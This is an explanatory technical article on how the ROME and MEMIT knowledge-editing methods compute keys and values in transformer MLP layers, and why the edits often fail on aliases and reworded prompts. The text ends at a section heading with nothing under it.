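# Context-dependent keys in ROME and MEMIT, and why edits miss aliases and paraphrases

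## How a language model recalls a fact about a named subject

Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact that a trained language model outputs, without retraining the model and, ideally, without disturbing anything else it has learned. One family of methods, called locate-then-edit, picks a layer that seems to hold the fact and changes that layer's weights with a closed-form update, a formula solved once instead of a long training run. The two best-known methods, both from 2022, are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact into one layer, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which writes many facts at once over several layers.

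Researchers usually test editing methods by inserting a false fact, because a model that then states it must have got it from the edit. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Slovenia belongs to the continent of", which a model completes with "Europe". An edit can change that answer to "Antarctica", but it often fails when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia" instead, although the country is the same. In the paper's tests on LLaMA-2-7B, ROME succeeded on every prompt it had edited but on only about three in five of the reworded names.

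An alias is another name for the same subject, as "Republic of Slovenia" is for "Slovenia". Each way of writing a name is a surface form. ROME and MEMIT both tie the new fact to an internal vector that the model computes at the end of the subject's name. That vector depends on the name's surface form and on the text before the name.

### From a name to a vector

In the editing literature, a fact is written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Slovenia, belongs to the continent of, Europe). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model supplies the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. The triple also has a direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the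 Space Needle" need separate edits.

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in the example of Yan and colleagues "Slovenia" splits into "Sloven" and "ia". For each token the model keeps a vector, the hidden state, and every layer adds two contributions to it. With $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

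The term $a$ comes from attention, which gathers information from the hidden states of other tokens. In GPT-style models, attention can use only the token itself and earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token position at a time. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

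Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of the subject's name is the first position where the model has access to the whole name. In "Slovenia belongs to the continent of", where the name is split into "Sloven" and "ia", the hidden state at "ia" can draw on the full name but not on the words after it. It can also draw on any text before the name, whether that text is part of the name ("Republic of") or an unrelated paragraph. The hidden states at "ia" can therefore differ between "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia", even though both names end in the same letters.

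Each MLP has two matrices. The up-projection expands the incoming vector, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and the down-projection shrinks it back to the size of the hidden state:

$$k = \sigma\big(W_{up}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W k,$$

where $\gamma$ is a normalization and $\sigma$ the nonlinearity. ROME and MEMIT leave the up-projection alone and change only the down-projection $W$. The vector that enters $W$ is the key, $k$, and the vector that comes out is the value, $v$. (Attention layers have "keys" and "values" of their own, which are unrelated.)

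### The down-projection matrix as a memory

The words key and value come from an old idea, the linear associative memory, which James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen each described in 1972. Any matrix can act as a store of paired vectors. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the matching values as the columns of $V$, and choose $W$ so that

$$W K \approx V,$$

with the smallest total squared error. If the keys span the whole input space, the solution is $W = V K^{\top}(K K^{\top})^{-1}$. Multiplying $W$ by a stored key then returns roughly the stored value, $Wk \approx v$.

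Retrieval from such a store differs from a lookup in a database, where a key matches an entry or does not. Yan and colleagues spell out what happens when some new vector $k$ comes in. Substituting the solution for $W$ gives

$$W k = V\alpha = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha = K^{\top}(K K^{\top})^{-1}k,$$

so the output is a weighted sum of all the stored values, and the weights depend on how the new key relates to the old ones. A key that lies halfway between two stored keys returns the average of what those two return. There is always some answer, and nothing in the arithmetic marks a poor match. An edit attached to one key can therefore reach a neighbouring key in part, or hardly at all.

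A language model's MLP weights come from training rather than from a list of pairs, so calling the MLP a memory is an interpretation of those weights. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that in the middle layers, the MLP takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs a vector that encodes properties of that subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt. If that is right, changing $W$ to insert a new pair should make the model state the new fact. Before trying this, they needed to know at which token the pair belongs.

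### Why the last token of the subject

The evidence comes from causal tracing, which corrupts the model's input representation of the subject and then looks for internal states that recover the correct answer when restored to their original values. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports results for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly.

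Each fact is tested under three conditions. In the clean run, the model processes the ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenters save every hidden state. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% across the sample. In the corrupted run, they obscure the subject by adding random noise to the input vectors of its tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The average probability of the correct object fell to 8.47%, and the average total effect of the noise was 18.6 percentage points. The restored run uses the same noisy input, but the experimenters replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run, then let the computation continue. The indirect effect of that state is the resulting increase in the correct object's probability over the corrupted run.

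Averaged over the facts, the large indirect effects fall in two places. One is the last token of the prompt in the top layers, which is no surprise, since the model reads its prediction off there. The other is the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the effect peaks at 8.7 points at layer 15, nearly half of the total. (The paper's appendix puts the restored probability at this peak at 15.0%, a rise of only about 6.5 points. The two figures do not agree, but even the lower one is about a third of the total effect.)

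Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention contributions separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect reached 6.6 points and the attention effect 1.6. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer had a negligible effect, so both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, a detail that later accounts tend to omit. The figures favour the MLP over attention, but they do not show that any single layer holds the fact. Meng and colleagues conclude that the decisive information accumulates across layers.

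Another experiment restored a clean hidden state while keeping the subject token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring one in a higher layer worked almost as well as before. The clean state in a low layer evidently helps only because MLPs in later layers process it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such difference between low and high layers.

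To find where edits work, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and transferred best to reworded prompts at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens transferred poorly, changed the model's output for other subjects, or both. These results are more direct evidence for the choice of token than tracing, which does not by itself show where an edit will work.

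These results are averages, and some names behave differently. In "Windows Media Player", the word that triggers recall of the manufacturer is "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it is "Madame". ROME still reads its key at the last token of the name, but this choice has weaker support when the informative part of the name comes early.

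Studies of newer models also find strong effects at the last subject token. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tracing on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found the same early site, with the effect coming mainly from the MLP. They found a weaker effect there in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words and can attend in both directions. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) examines knowledge of general rules, such as formulas, in four models. It also places the strongest effects at the last subject token, though at different depths for a formula and for an instance of it.

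The role of the MLP is less settled. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. The GPT and LLaMA families mostly matched the original picture, but in Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen, early attention layers at the last subject token contributed heavily. Choe and colleagues conclude that these layers matter more than the MLPs, but their results are mixed. Cutting the most important MLP layers out of the path in Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the tracing effect by 84%, while doing the same for attention reduced it by 8%. Switching the modules off, however, revealed a large contribution from early attention. Park and Jo found early attention to be only a secondary site in Qwen2.5-7B. Editing an MLP in a Qwen model therefore probably still changes part of the mechanism, though perhaps a smaller part than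 in GPT-2 XL.

Causal tracing has fared worst as a guide to which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and compared, for each fact, the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. At ROME's default layer, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The paper does not dispute the role of the last subject token, and credits tracing with helping to reveal it.

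In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing only partly overlap with the layers found by tracing, so they chose layers by measuring edits directly. *Moir* (2026) still selects its edit layers by tracing, even though it reports that the tracing peak in a Qwen3 model moves from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

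### What counts as a successful edit

Three scores recur in this literature. Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score is success on reworded versions of that prompt. Locality, which some papers call specificity or the neighborhood score, is the share of facts about other subjects that the edit leaves unchanged.

Much of the testing uses CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built for the purpose. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, with the edit prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". One of its two paraphrases is "Gazi University is headquartered in". Ten neighbouring prompts cover other organizations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, and the edit should not change their answers. A careless edit is more likely to change these facts than random ones because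 they share the edited subject's old object, Ankara.

The scores also depend on how success is defined, which differs between papers. Under the comparison rule, which Meng and colleagues use for CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. Under the top-prediction rule, the new object must be the model's most probable answer. Meng and colleagues apply this rule to zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and Yan and colleagues apply it to CounterFact. If an edited model gives the new object "Antarctica" 4%, the old object "Europe" 3% and some third word 30%, the edit passes the comparison rule but fails the top-prediction rule because the third word is more probable. The comparison rule is so lenient that an unedited GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% for efficacy on CounterFact, because in those cases the new, false object was already more probable than the true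 one.

Hase and colleagues use a different scale, dividing the rise in the new object's probability by the largest rise possible, so that going from 2% to 51% scores one half. Park and Jo have the model generate text and check whether the new object appears in it. Percentages from papers with different scoring rules cannot be compared directly, and the scores differ most for partial edits, the kind that a changed key should produce.

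A method could get a paraphrase score of 100% on CounterFact and still fail for every alias of the subject. According to Hase and colleagues, the CounterFact paraphrases reword the relation and often put unrelated text in front, but they always keep the subject's exact wording, such as "Gazi University".

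## How ROME and MEMIT compute a key and write a value

To make a model say that Slovenia is in Antarctica, ROME needs a key that represents "Slovenia" and a value that leads the model to answer "Antarctica". It reads the key from the model, finds the value by optimization, and then solves for a new down-projection matrix that maps the key to the value. MEMIT does much the same for thousands of facts at a time, but it fits each fact only approximately and spreads the change across several layers. To help an edit work in different contexts, both methods put short model-generated prefixes before the subject and the edit prompt.

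### Reading the key

ROME edits a single layer, $l^*$, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in GPT-J. To get one key, it runs the model on a text that ends with the subject's name and reads the key at the last token. Because the key varies with the text before the name, Meng and colleagues average it over several texts that all end with the same name:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

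Here $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j$ is one of $N$ prefixes, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. The function $k(x)$ returns the key at the last token of $x$ in layer $l^*$. The starred key, or prefixed key, is the one the edit will use.

Suppose the model generates the prefixes "The weather was cold" and "I have two sisters". ROME reads one key from "The weather was cold. Slovenia" and another from "I have two sisters. Slovenia", and $k_*$ lies halfway between them. With more prefixes, $k_*$ is the mean of the sampled keys, which is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to them. It may not equal the key that any real text produces.

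The words after the subject cannot influence the key, so $k_*$ does not encode the relation "belongs to the continent of". An edit to Slovenia's capital would use the same key with a different value.

Descriptions of the method differ slightly in how they treat words before the subject. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, write the key as $k(x_j + p)$, where $x_j$ is the sampled prefix and $p$ is the edit prompt up to the end of the subject's name. This makes no difference for "Slovenia belongs to the continent of", which starts with the name. In "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", however, this definition puts "The headquarters of" between the sampled prefix and the name, so those words affect the key.

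### How many prefixes, and what kind

In the main text of the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues report sampling 50 random token sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, but in the appendix on implementation they report sampling 20 texts, ten of length 5 and ten of length 10. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the same 20 in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced MEMIT, when they list the defaults in ROME's released code. The experiments therefore probably used 20, although later papers, including one by Gupta and colleagues, repeat the figure of 50.

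In one public version of ROME's code, the model generates prefixes by continuing five common opening words ("The", "Therefore", "Because", "I" and "You"). The code puts a full stop after each continuation and then adds the edit prompt. The list also includes an empty prefix, so with the default settings the average covers 21 texts, one of which is the bare prompt. The code generates this list once and reuses it for later edits, so edits to Slovenia and to Gazi University share their prefixes. In MEMIT's published code, prefixes also begin with a few common words, although the MEMIT paper mentions neither these words nor a number.

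These texts cover a narrow range because they are all a few words long, generated by the model itself, and unrelated to the subject. In practice, the text before a prompt can be longer or more relevant, and *Context Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that edits often fail when other text comes first. Every sampled text also ends with the same written name. The sample for "Slovenia" has different openings, but it includes "Republic of Slovenia" only if the model happens to generate "Republic of" just before the name.

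### Choosing the value

ROME finds the value by trying out vectors in the running model. It replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a candidate vector $z$ and lets the remaining layers continue as usual. If the model then answers "Antarctica", the candidate does what the edit requires. An optimizer adjusts $z$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big),$$

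and the best candidate becomes the value $v_*$. In this formula $o^*$ is the new object ("Antarctica"), $p$ is the full edit prompt, and $x_j$ are the prefixes. $P$ stands for the probabilities from the original model, and $P_z$ for those from the same model with $z$ inserted. The prompt $p'$ has the form "{subject} is a", so here it is "Slovenia is a".

The first term is small when "Antarctica" is a probable answer after every prefix. The second term penalizes a value that changes how the model continues "Slovenia is a". It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without this penalty, the optimizer could find a vector that produces "Antarctica" but also makes the model treat Slovenia as something other than a country.

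Meng and colleagues call this side effect essence drift, and the penalty does not always prevent it. After ROME changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game in one sample as a standard for Microsoft Office. The penalty in the formula also applies only to the prompt "{subject} is a" without a sampled prefix.

The optimizer runs for at most 20 steps and stops early when the loss reaches 0.05. If the penalty is close to zero at that point, the geometric mean of the new object's probability over the prefixes is roughly 95%. The weight ROME gives the penalty is less clear. The ROME paper's appendix sets it to 100, whereas the MEMIT paper lists 0.0625 as the default for GPT-J in the released code, a 1,600-fold difference.

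The loss uses the same sampled prefixes $x_j$ as the average for the key, and the code uses a single list for both. Changing the prefixes therefore changes both the key and the value, so a researcher can't tell from a better score alone whether the new key or the new value caused the improvement.

During the search for the value, the model receives exactly $z$ after every prefix, whatever the key is. The edited model instead gets the value from the edited matrix, which returns exactly $v_*$ only for the averaged key. Each sampled prefix gives its own key, which usually differs from the average, so a low loss at the end of the optimization does not guarantee that the edit works equally well after those prefixes.

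### Solving for the new matrix

Once ROME has $k_*$ and $v_*$, it looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that returns the new value for the new key and otherwise fits the old pairs as closely as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values already in the memory. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*},$$

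where $W$ is the original matrix and $C = KK^{\top}$ is the covariance matrix of the old keys. (The name is loose, since nobody subtracts the mean first.)

If $W$ is the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, it satisfies $WC = VK^{\top}$. The constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ adds a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, so the new matrix satisfies $\hat W C = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and the constraint then determines $\Lambda$.

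The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value that the edit needs and the value that the old matrix returns. The fraction multiplies this one column by one row, $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, which is why the method has "rank-one" in its name. Applying the new matrix to $k_*$ makes the row and the denominator cancel, and exactly $v_*$ remains. For any other key, the update adds the same column multiplied by a number that depends on how that key compares with $k_*$. (ROME's original released code departs from the formula by combining a prefixed key with an unprefixed one.)

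To see what $C$ does, suppose keys have only two entries, which vary independently around zero. In ordinary text the first entry has a mean square of 9 and the second a mean square of 1, so $C = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$. If $k_* = (1, 1)$, then $C^{-1}k_* = (1/9, 1)$, and dividing by the denominator, 10/9, gives the row $(0.1, 0.9)$. The update depends mostly on the second entry, even though both entries of $k_*$ are equal, because ordinary keys tend to be larger in the first entry and an update that relied on it would disturb many other outputs.

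No one has a list of the keys that a language model stored during training, so $C$ has to be estimated. Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys, taking every token, not only subject names. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so $C$ is a 6,400 by 6,400 matrix. Its overall scale doesn't affect ROME, because doubling $C$ halves both the row and the denominator.

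The derivation assumes that training has made $W$ the best fit to some set of key-value pairs. Gupta and colleagues reach the same update without this assumption by finding the matrix that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ while changing the outputs for old keys as little as possible. Both derivations guarantee the exact output $v_*$ only for the averaged key $k_*$.

### Many facts and several layers

ROME writes one fact per update, and repeated updates damage each other. When the MEMIT paper applied ROME one fact at a time to GPT-J, ROME's performance on CounterFact was stable up to about 10 edits and declined from 32 onwards. After 10,000 edits, efficacy under the comparison rule was 50.2% for ROME and 98.9% for MEMIT.

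MEMIT writes a whole batch with one update per layer. Let the columns of $K_E$ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of $V_E$ their values. An exact constraint for every fact would be demanding, so MEMIT adds the errors on the new facts to the errors on the old ones and minimizes the total. The resulting change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = R\,K_E^{\top}\big(\lambda C + K_E K_E^{\top}\big)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_E - W K_E.$$

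Each column of $R$ is the gap for one fact. $C$ is now the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary keys, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old facts relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 4,000 when it applies MEMIT to a LLaMA model.

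The effect of $\lambda$ is easiest to see for a batch of one fact in one layer. Writing $q = k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$, the formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by

$$\frac{q}{\lambda + q}.$$

ROME closes the whole gap at the edited key, while MEMIT closes only this fraction of it. In the MEMIT paper's tests on GPT-J, raising $\lambda$ improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and the paraphrase score, as expected from the fraction. The combined score was highest with $\lambda$ near 10,000.

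Meng and colleagues also spread each edit over several layers. Their causal tracing on GPT-J pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, each of which adds to the hidden state at the last subject token. They argue that many small changes should be more robust than one large change. When they compared layer ranges, editing more layers raised efficacy, paraphrase score and specificity, and editing late layers worked considerably worse.

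The value in MEMIT is therefore a target for the hidden state after the last edited layer, $L$, and not for the output of a single MLP. For fact $i$, the method looks for a vector $\delta_i$ such that adding it to the hidden state $h_i^L$ makes the new object probable:

$$z_i = h_i^L + \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log P_{\delta}\big[o_i \mid x_j + p_i\big].$$

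The prefixes $x_j$, of which there are now $P$, serve the same purpose as in ROME. $P_\delta$ denotes the probabilities after adding $\delta$ to the hidden state at the last subject token in layer $L$. The published formula contains no penalty for essence drift, but "Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion" lists a penalty weight of 0.0625 among MEMIT's settings for GPT-J. Meng and colleagues also limit the length of $\delta_i$ to 0.75 times that of the original hidden state in GPT-J and 0.3 times in GPT-NeoX.

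MEMIT computes all the targets $z_i$ before it changes any weights. It then works upwards through the layers. At each layer $l$ it

1. runs the model with the layers edited so far and measures the remaining gap, $z_i - h_i^L$, for every fact;
2. reads a fresh key for every fact, again averaged over the prefixes;
3. assigns the layer a share of the gap, $(z_i - h_i^L)/(L - l + 1)$;
4. computes $\Delta$ from these keys and shares and adds it to the layer's matrix.

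In GPT-J, layer 3's share is one sixth of the gap, layer 4's is one fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, whose share is everything left. If every layer produced its full share and later layers passed it on unchanged, each layer would contribute one sixth of the original gap.

MEMIT has to recompute the keys at each layer because an edit at layer 3 changes the hidden state at the last subject token, which feeds the MLP in layer 4 and changes its key. From layer 4 onwards, the keys depend on how well the earlier updates took effect, as well as on the subject's name and the text before it.

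The MEMIT paper defines $h_i^L$ as the hidden state for the edit prompt without a prefix, so the gap is measured from the bare prompt, while the key used to produce the correction is an average over prefixed texts.

The soft fit and the spreading across layers can each be used outside MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues applied them separately and compared MEMIT with a corrected version of ROME on 1,000 CounterFact facts, edited one at a time. With a single edited layer, the paraphrase scores under the comparison rule were almost equal in GPT-2 XL (97.9% for ROME, 97.85% for MEMIT) and GPT-J (97.25% and 97.05%). In Llama-2-7B, ROME scored 96.7% and MEMIT 91.7%, but the difference nearly vanished when both methods edited several layers. For single facts, at least, the choice between an exact and a soft fit usually matters little.

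### What the averaging was meant to do

The ROME paper aims for a key that "accounts for the different contexts in which s could appear". It also says that the prefixes in the value optimization encourage robustness under differing contexts, and the MEMIT paper says that they aid generalization across contexts. These statements all concern text around the subject, and neither paper presents the averaging as a way to cover other names for the subject. The ROME paper's appendix also reports brief trials with other sets of prefixes and with none.

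Gupta and colleagues describe the aim of the prefixes more broadly, as making the key robust to paraphrasing. That description fits paraphrases that put new text before the subject. A paraphrase that changes only the words after the subject leaves the key unchanged, so the prefixes can help only through the value.

Gupta and colleagues give a second reason for averaging over prefixed prompts, which concerns edits to different facts. Two prompts may have very similar unprefixed keys, and they say that averaging moves these keys further apart. This would be useful in a batch, because if two facts share a key but need different values, no matrix can map the key to both, and a least-squares fit produces a compromise between them.

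Averaging does not guarantee this separation. If a prefix added the same vector to the key of every name, averaging would shift all the keys together and leave the distances between them unchanged. If the prompts for two facts about Slovenia both start with the name, their keys are identical after each prefix, so their averages are identical too. The claim can hold only where a prefix affects two names differently, and Gupta and colleagues do not measure how often that happens.

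Gupta and colleagues' own batch method, EMMET, gives some reason for doubt. It extends ROME's exact constraint to batches of edits, which requires inverting the matrix $K_E^{\top}C^{-1}K_E$, which compares every edited key with every other. They found that this matrix was often close to singular, which amplified small numerical errors, so they had to add 0.1 to its diagonal. Near-duplicate keys can make the matrix close to singular, but so can large differences in the size of the keys.

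With that adjustment, EMMET performed almost identically to MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 facts and damaged the model's performance on other language tasks to a similar degree. Gupta and colleagues had hoped that an exact fit would do less harm. They believe it didn't because the key, an average over random prefixes, only approximates the ideal representation of a fact, so fitting it exactly brings no benefit. This explanation is consistent with how ROME works, since its edit is exact only for the averaged key, which the model seldom if ever computes when someone uses it.

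## What the algebra predicts when the key differs at test time

ROME's edited matrix returns the new value $v_*$ exactly only for the averaged key $k_*$. When a user types "Republic of Slovenia belongs to the continent of", the model computes a different key, $k$. Multiplying the edited matrix by that key gives

$$\hat W k = Wk + \beta\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \beta = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

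The first term is what the original matrix returns for the same key. The second is the correction that the edit makes at its own key, multiplied by $\beta$, the share of that correction the test prompt receives. If $\beta$ is 1, the test prompt gets the whole correction, and if it is 0, the matrix gives the same output as before the edit. $\beta$ can also fall between 0 and 1, so an edit can partly affect other prompts.

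### How the share depends on the two keys

The numerator of $\beta$ is the whitened similarity of the two keys, their inner product weighted by the inverse of $C$. The denominator is the whitened similarity of $k_*$ to itself. In the earlier two-entry example, where $C = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$ and $k_* = (1, 1)$, this gives $\beta = 0.1k_1 + 0.9k_2$. The keys $(0.5, 1)$ and $(1, 0.5)$ are at the same distance and angle from $k_*$, yet $(0.5, 1)$ receives 95% of the edit and $(1, 0.5)$ only 55%. Cosine similarity between keys can therefore be a poor predictor of whether an edit will carry over.

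Whitening multiplies every key by $C^{-1/2}$, which in the example means dividing the first entry by 3. Ordinary keys then have the same mean square in every direction, and the whitened similarity is a plain dot product. In these coordinates, $\beta$ is the signed length of the test key's projection onto the edit key, divided by the edit key's length. If the test key points the same way as $k_*$ but is twice as long, $\beta$ is 2 and the correction doubles, while a key that points the opposite way makes $\beta$ negative and reverses the correction's sign.

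The same output can also be written in a form that separates new from old. Split the test key into $\beta k_*$ and a remainder $r$ whose whitened similarity to $k_*$ is zero. The update has no effect on $r$, so

$$\hat W k = \beta v_* + W r.$$

A test key thus returns a scaled copy of the new value plus whatever the old matrix stores for the rest of the key.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same ratio to explain why long series of edits damage a model. Each edit shifts the output for every other key by that key's share of the correction, and these shifts add up. The ideal share for an unrelated fact is 0, but Hu and colleagues show that every edit has side effects unless the keys of different facts are orthogonal in whitened coordinates. For an alias, the ideal share is 1. Because the same ratio applies in both cases, whether an edit can reach the aliases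 and spare the neighbours depends on where the model places their keys.

The value does not affect these shares. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which introduced the rank-one update for image generators, points out that the update's direction, $C^{-1}k_*$, depends only on the chosen key and the statistics of ordinary keys. A longer correction strengthens the edit at the alias, but also at every unrelated key in the same proportion.

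MEMIT's formula gives a similar result. For one fact in one layer, a test key receives

$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{\lambda + q}\,\beta\,(v_* - Wk_*),$$

with $q = k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$ as before. The soft fit weakens the edit at the alias and at the edit key by the same factor, so the alias still receives $\beta$ times as much as the edit key does. In a larger batch, a test key can also pick up parts of the corrections for other facts, if its key overlaps with theirs.

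Spreading the edit over several layers doesn't make up the shortfall for an alias. MEMIT measures the remaining correction on the edit prompt, so it doesn't compensate when an alias receives less. An alias that receives 30% of the correction at each layer ends up with roughly 30% of the total. This is approximate because the alias's key at each later layer depends on how much of the earlier corrections it received.

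The share $\beta$ describes a single matrix, whose output the model adds to a hidden state. This hidden state also differs between "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia", so the model can still give different answers to two prompts with the same $\beta$.

### Which rewordings can change the key

Words after the subject cannot change the key, so the edited matrix returns the same vector at the end of "Slovenia" whether the prompt continues with "belongs to the continent of" or "is part of the continent of", provided the tokenizer splits the name the same way. If the edit works for one wording and fails for the other, the cause lies in the value or in the later layers that use it. The optimizer found a value that yields "Antarctica" after the edit prompt, but its objective did not require "Antarctica" after any other wording.

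Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, checked this directly by measuring the average distance between the keys in a batch of facts written with the name first, in the form "John's father is Bob". When all the sentences had the same subject, the distance was zero in every layer.

In a batch, facts with the same key and different values therefore get a compromise. If two such facts need the corrections $r_1$ and $r_2$, MEMIT's formula gives both of them

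$$\frac{q}{\lambda + 2q}\,(r_1 + r_2),$$

which is at best the average of the two. Dong and colleagues built 100 false facts about a person called John Smith, and a second set with the same relations and objects but a different subject for each fact. When they edited all 100 facts in one batch, MEMIT succeeded on 99% to 100% of the facts with different subjects and on 27% to 38% of those about John Smith, depending on the model.

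To fix this, they optimized one shared value for all the facts about a subject, which raised the success rate for John Smith to between 51% and 71%. Those prompts all had the same key and value, so the model must have distinguished between relations such as father and birthplace after the edited layers. A failure that depends only on the words after the name can also arise there.

However, rewording the relation often changes where the name appears in the prompt. The edit prompt for Gazi University has "The headquarters of" before the name, while its paraphrase starts with the name, so the two keys can differ. A low paraphrase score on CounterFact may therefore result from a changed key, a value that suits only the edit prompt, or both.

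Text before the name can change the key even when attention carries no information from that text to the name. Meng and colleagues describe how GPT-2 XL includes a component for position in each token's input vector, so even a meaningless prefix changes the name's input vectors. Many tokenizers also treat a word at the start of a text as a different token from the same word after a space.

The same text can also affect the answer without involving the key. Xie, Cao and colleagues (*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, 2025) studied edited models that return to the old answer when a prefix mentions it. In their illustration, a model edited to name a new US president goes back to Joe Biden when the prompt starts with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?". To find where this happens, they ran the edited LLaMA-3-8B model with and without such a prefix, then copied one hidden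 state at a time from the prefixed run into the plain one.

Copying a hidden state at the last subject token had an effect mainly in the earlier layers, where it lowered the probability of the new answer. When Xie and colleagues translated the states at this token into word probabilities, they found that the prefix weakened the new answer in roughly layers 5 to 15, but the old answer still ranked behind it. At the last token of the prompt, copying a state from a later layer made the old answer more probable than the new one. They traced this reversal to particular attention heads in the later layers, which brought the old answer to the end of the prompt.

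A $\beta$ below 1 would produce the weakening at the last subject token, but Xie and colleagues did not compute $\beta$, and the prefix also changes the hidden state for reasons unrelated to the edited matrix. The reversal at the end of the prompt could happen even if the key had not changed. These prefixes were written to bring up the old answer, so attention in the later layers probably matters more here than it would after an unrelated paragraph. Even so, the result shows that an edit's failure after a prefix is not enough to infer a key mismatch.

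A different name for the subject usually changes the key as well. "Republic of Slovenia" adds text before the edited name, "Slovenia", but "Holland" and "the Netherlands" end in different tokens, so any similarity between their keys must come from what the model has learned about the country. The same is true when the tokenizer splits one name in two different ways.

Longer names that begin with the edited name are a special case. The edited matrix acts on every token of every prompt, including tokens in the middle of a name, so an edit to "Mitsubishi" also applies in full at the first word of "Mitsubishi Electric" if the preceding text and the tokens are the same. Whether the edit changes the answer depends on whether later layers use that token or the end of the longer name. Recall of the company's headquarters depends mainly on "Mitsubishi", so an edit could well spread from the shorter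 name to the longer one.

All of this depends on the causal attention mask. In the masked diffusion models that Park and Jo edited, attention runs in both directions, so the mask tokens that stand in for the answer can change the state at the last subject token, and therefore the key. Park and Jo therefore read the key from an input that already contains the mask tokens. When they varied the length of the generated text between 8 and 32 tokens, along with the number of generation steps, efficacy stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 in one model and between 0.93 and 0.95 in the other. Extra mask tokens after the prompt evidently did not change the key enough to have much effect on efficacy.

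### Bounds on the similarity of keys

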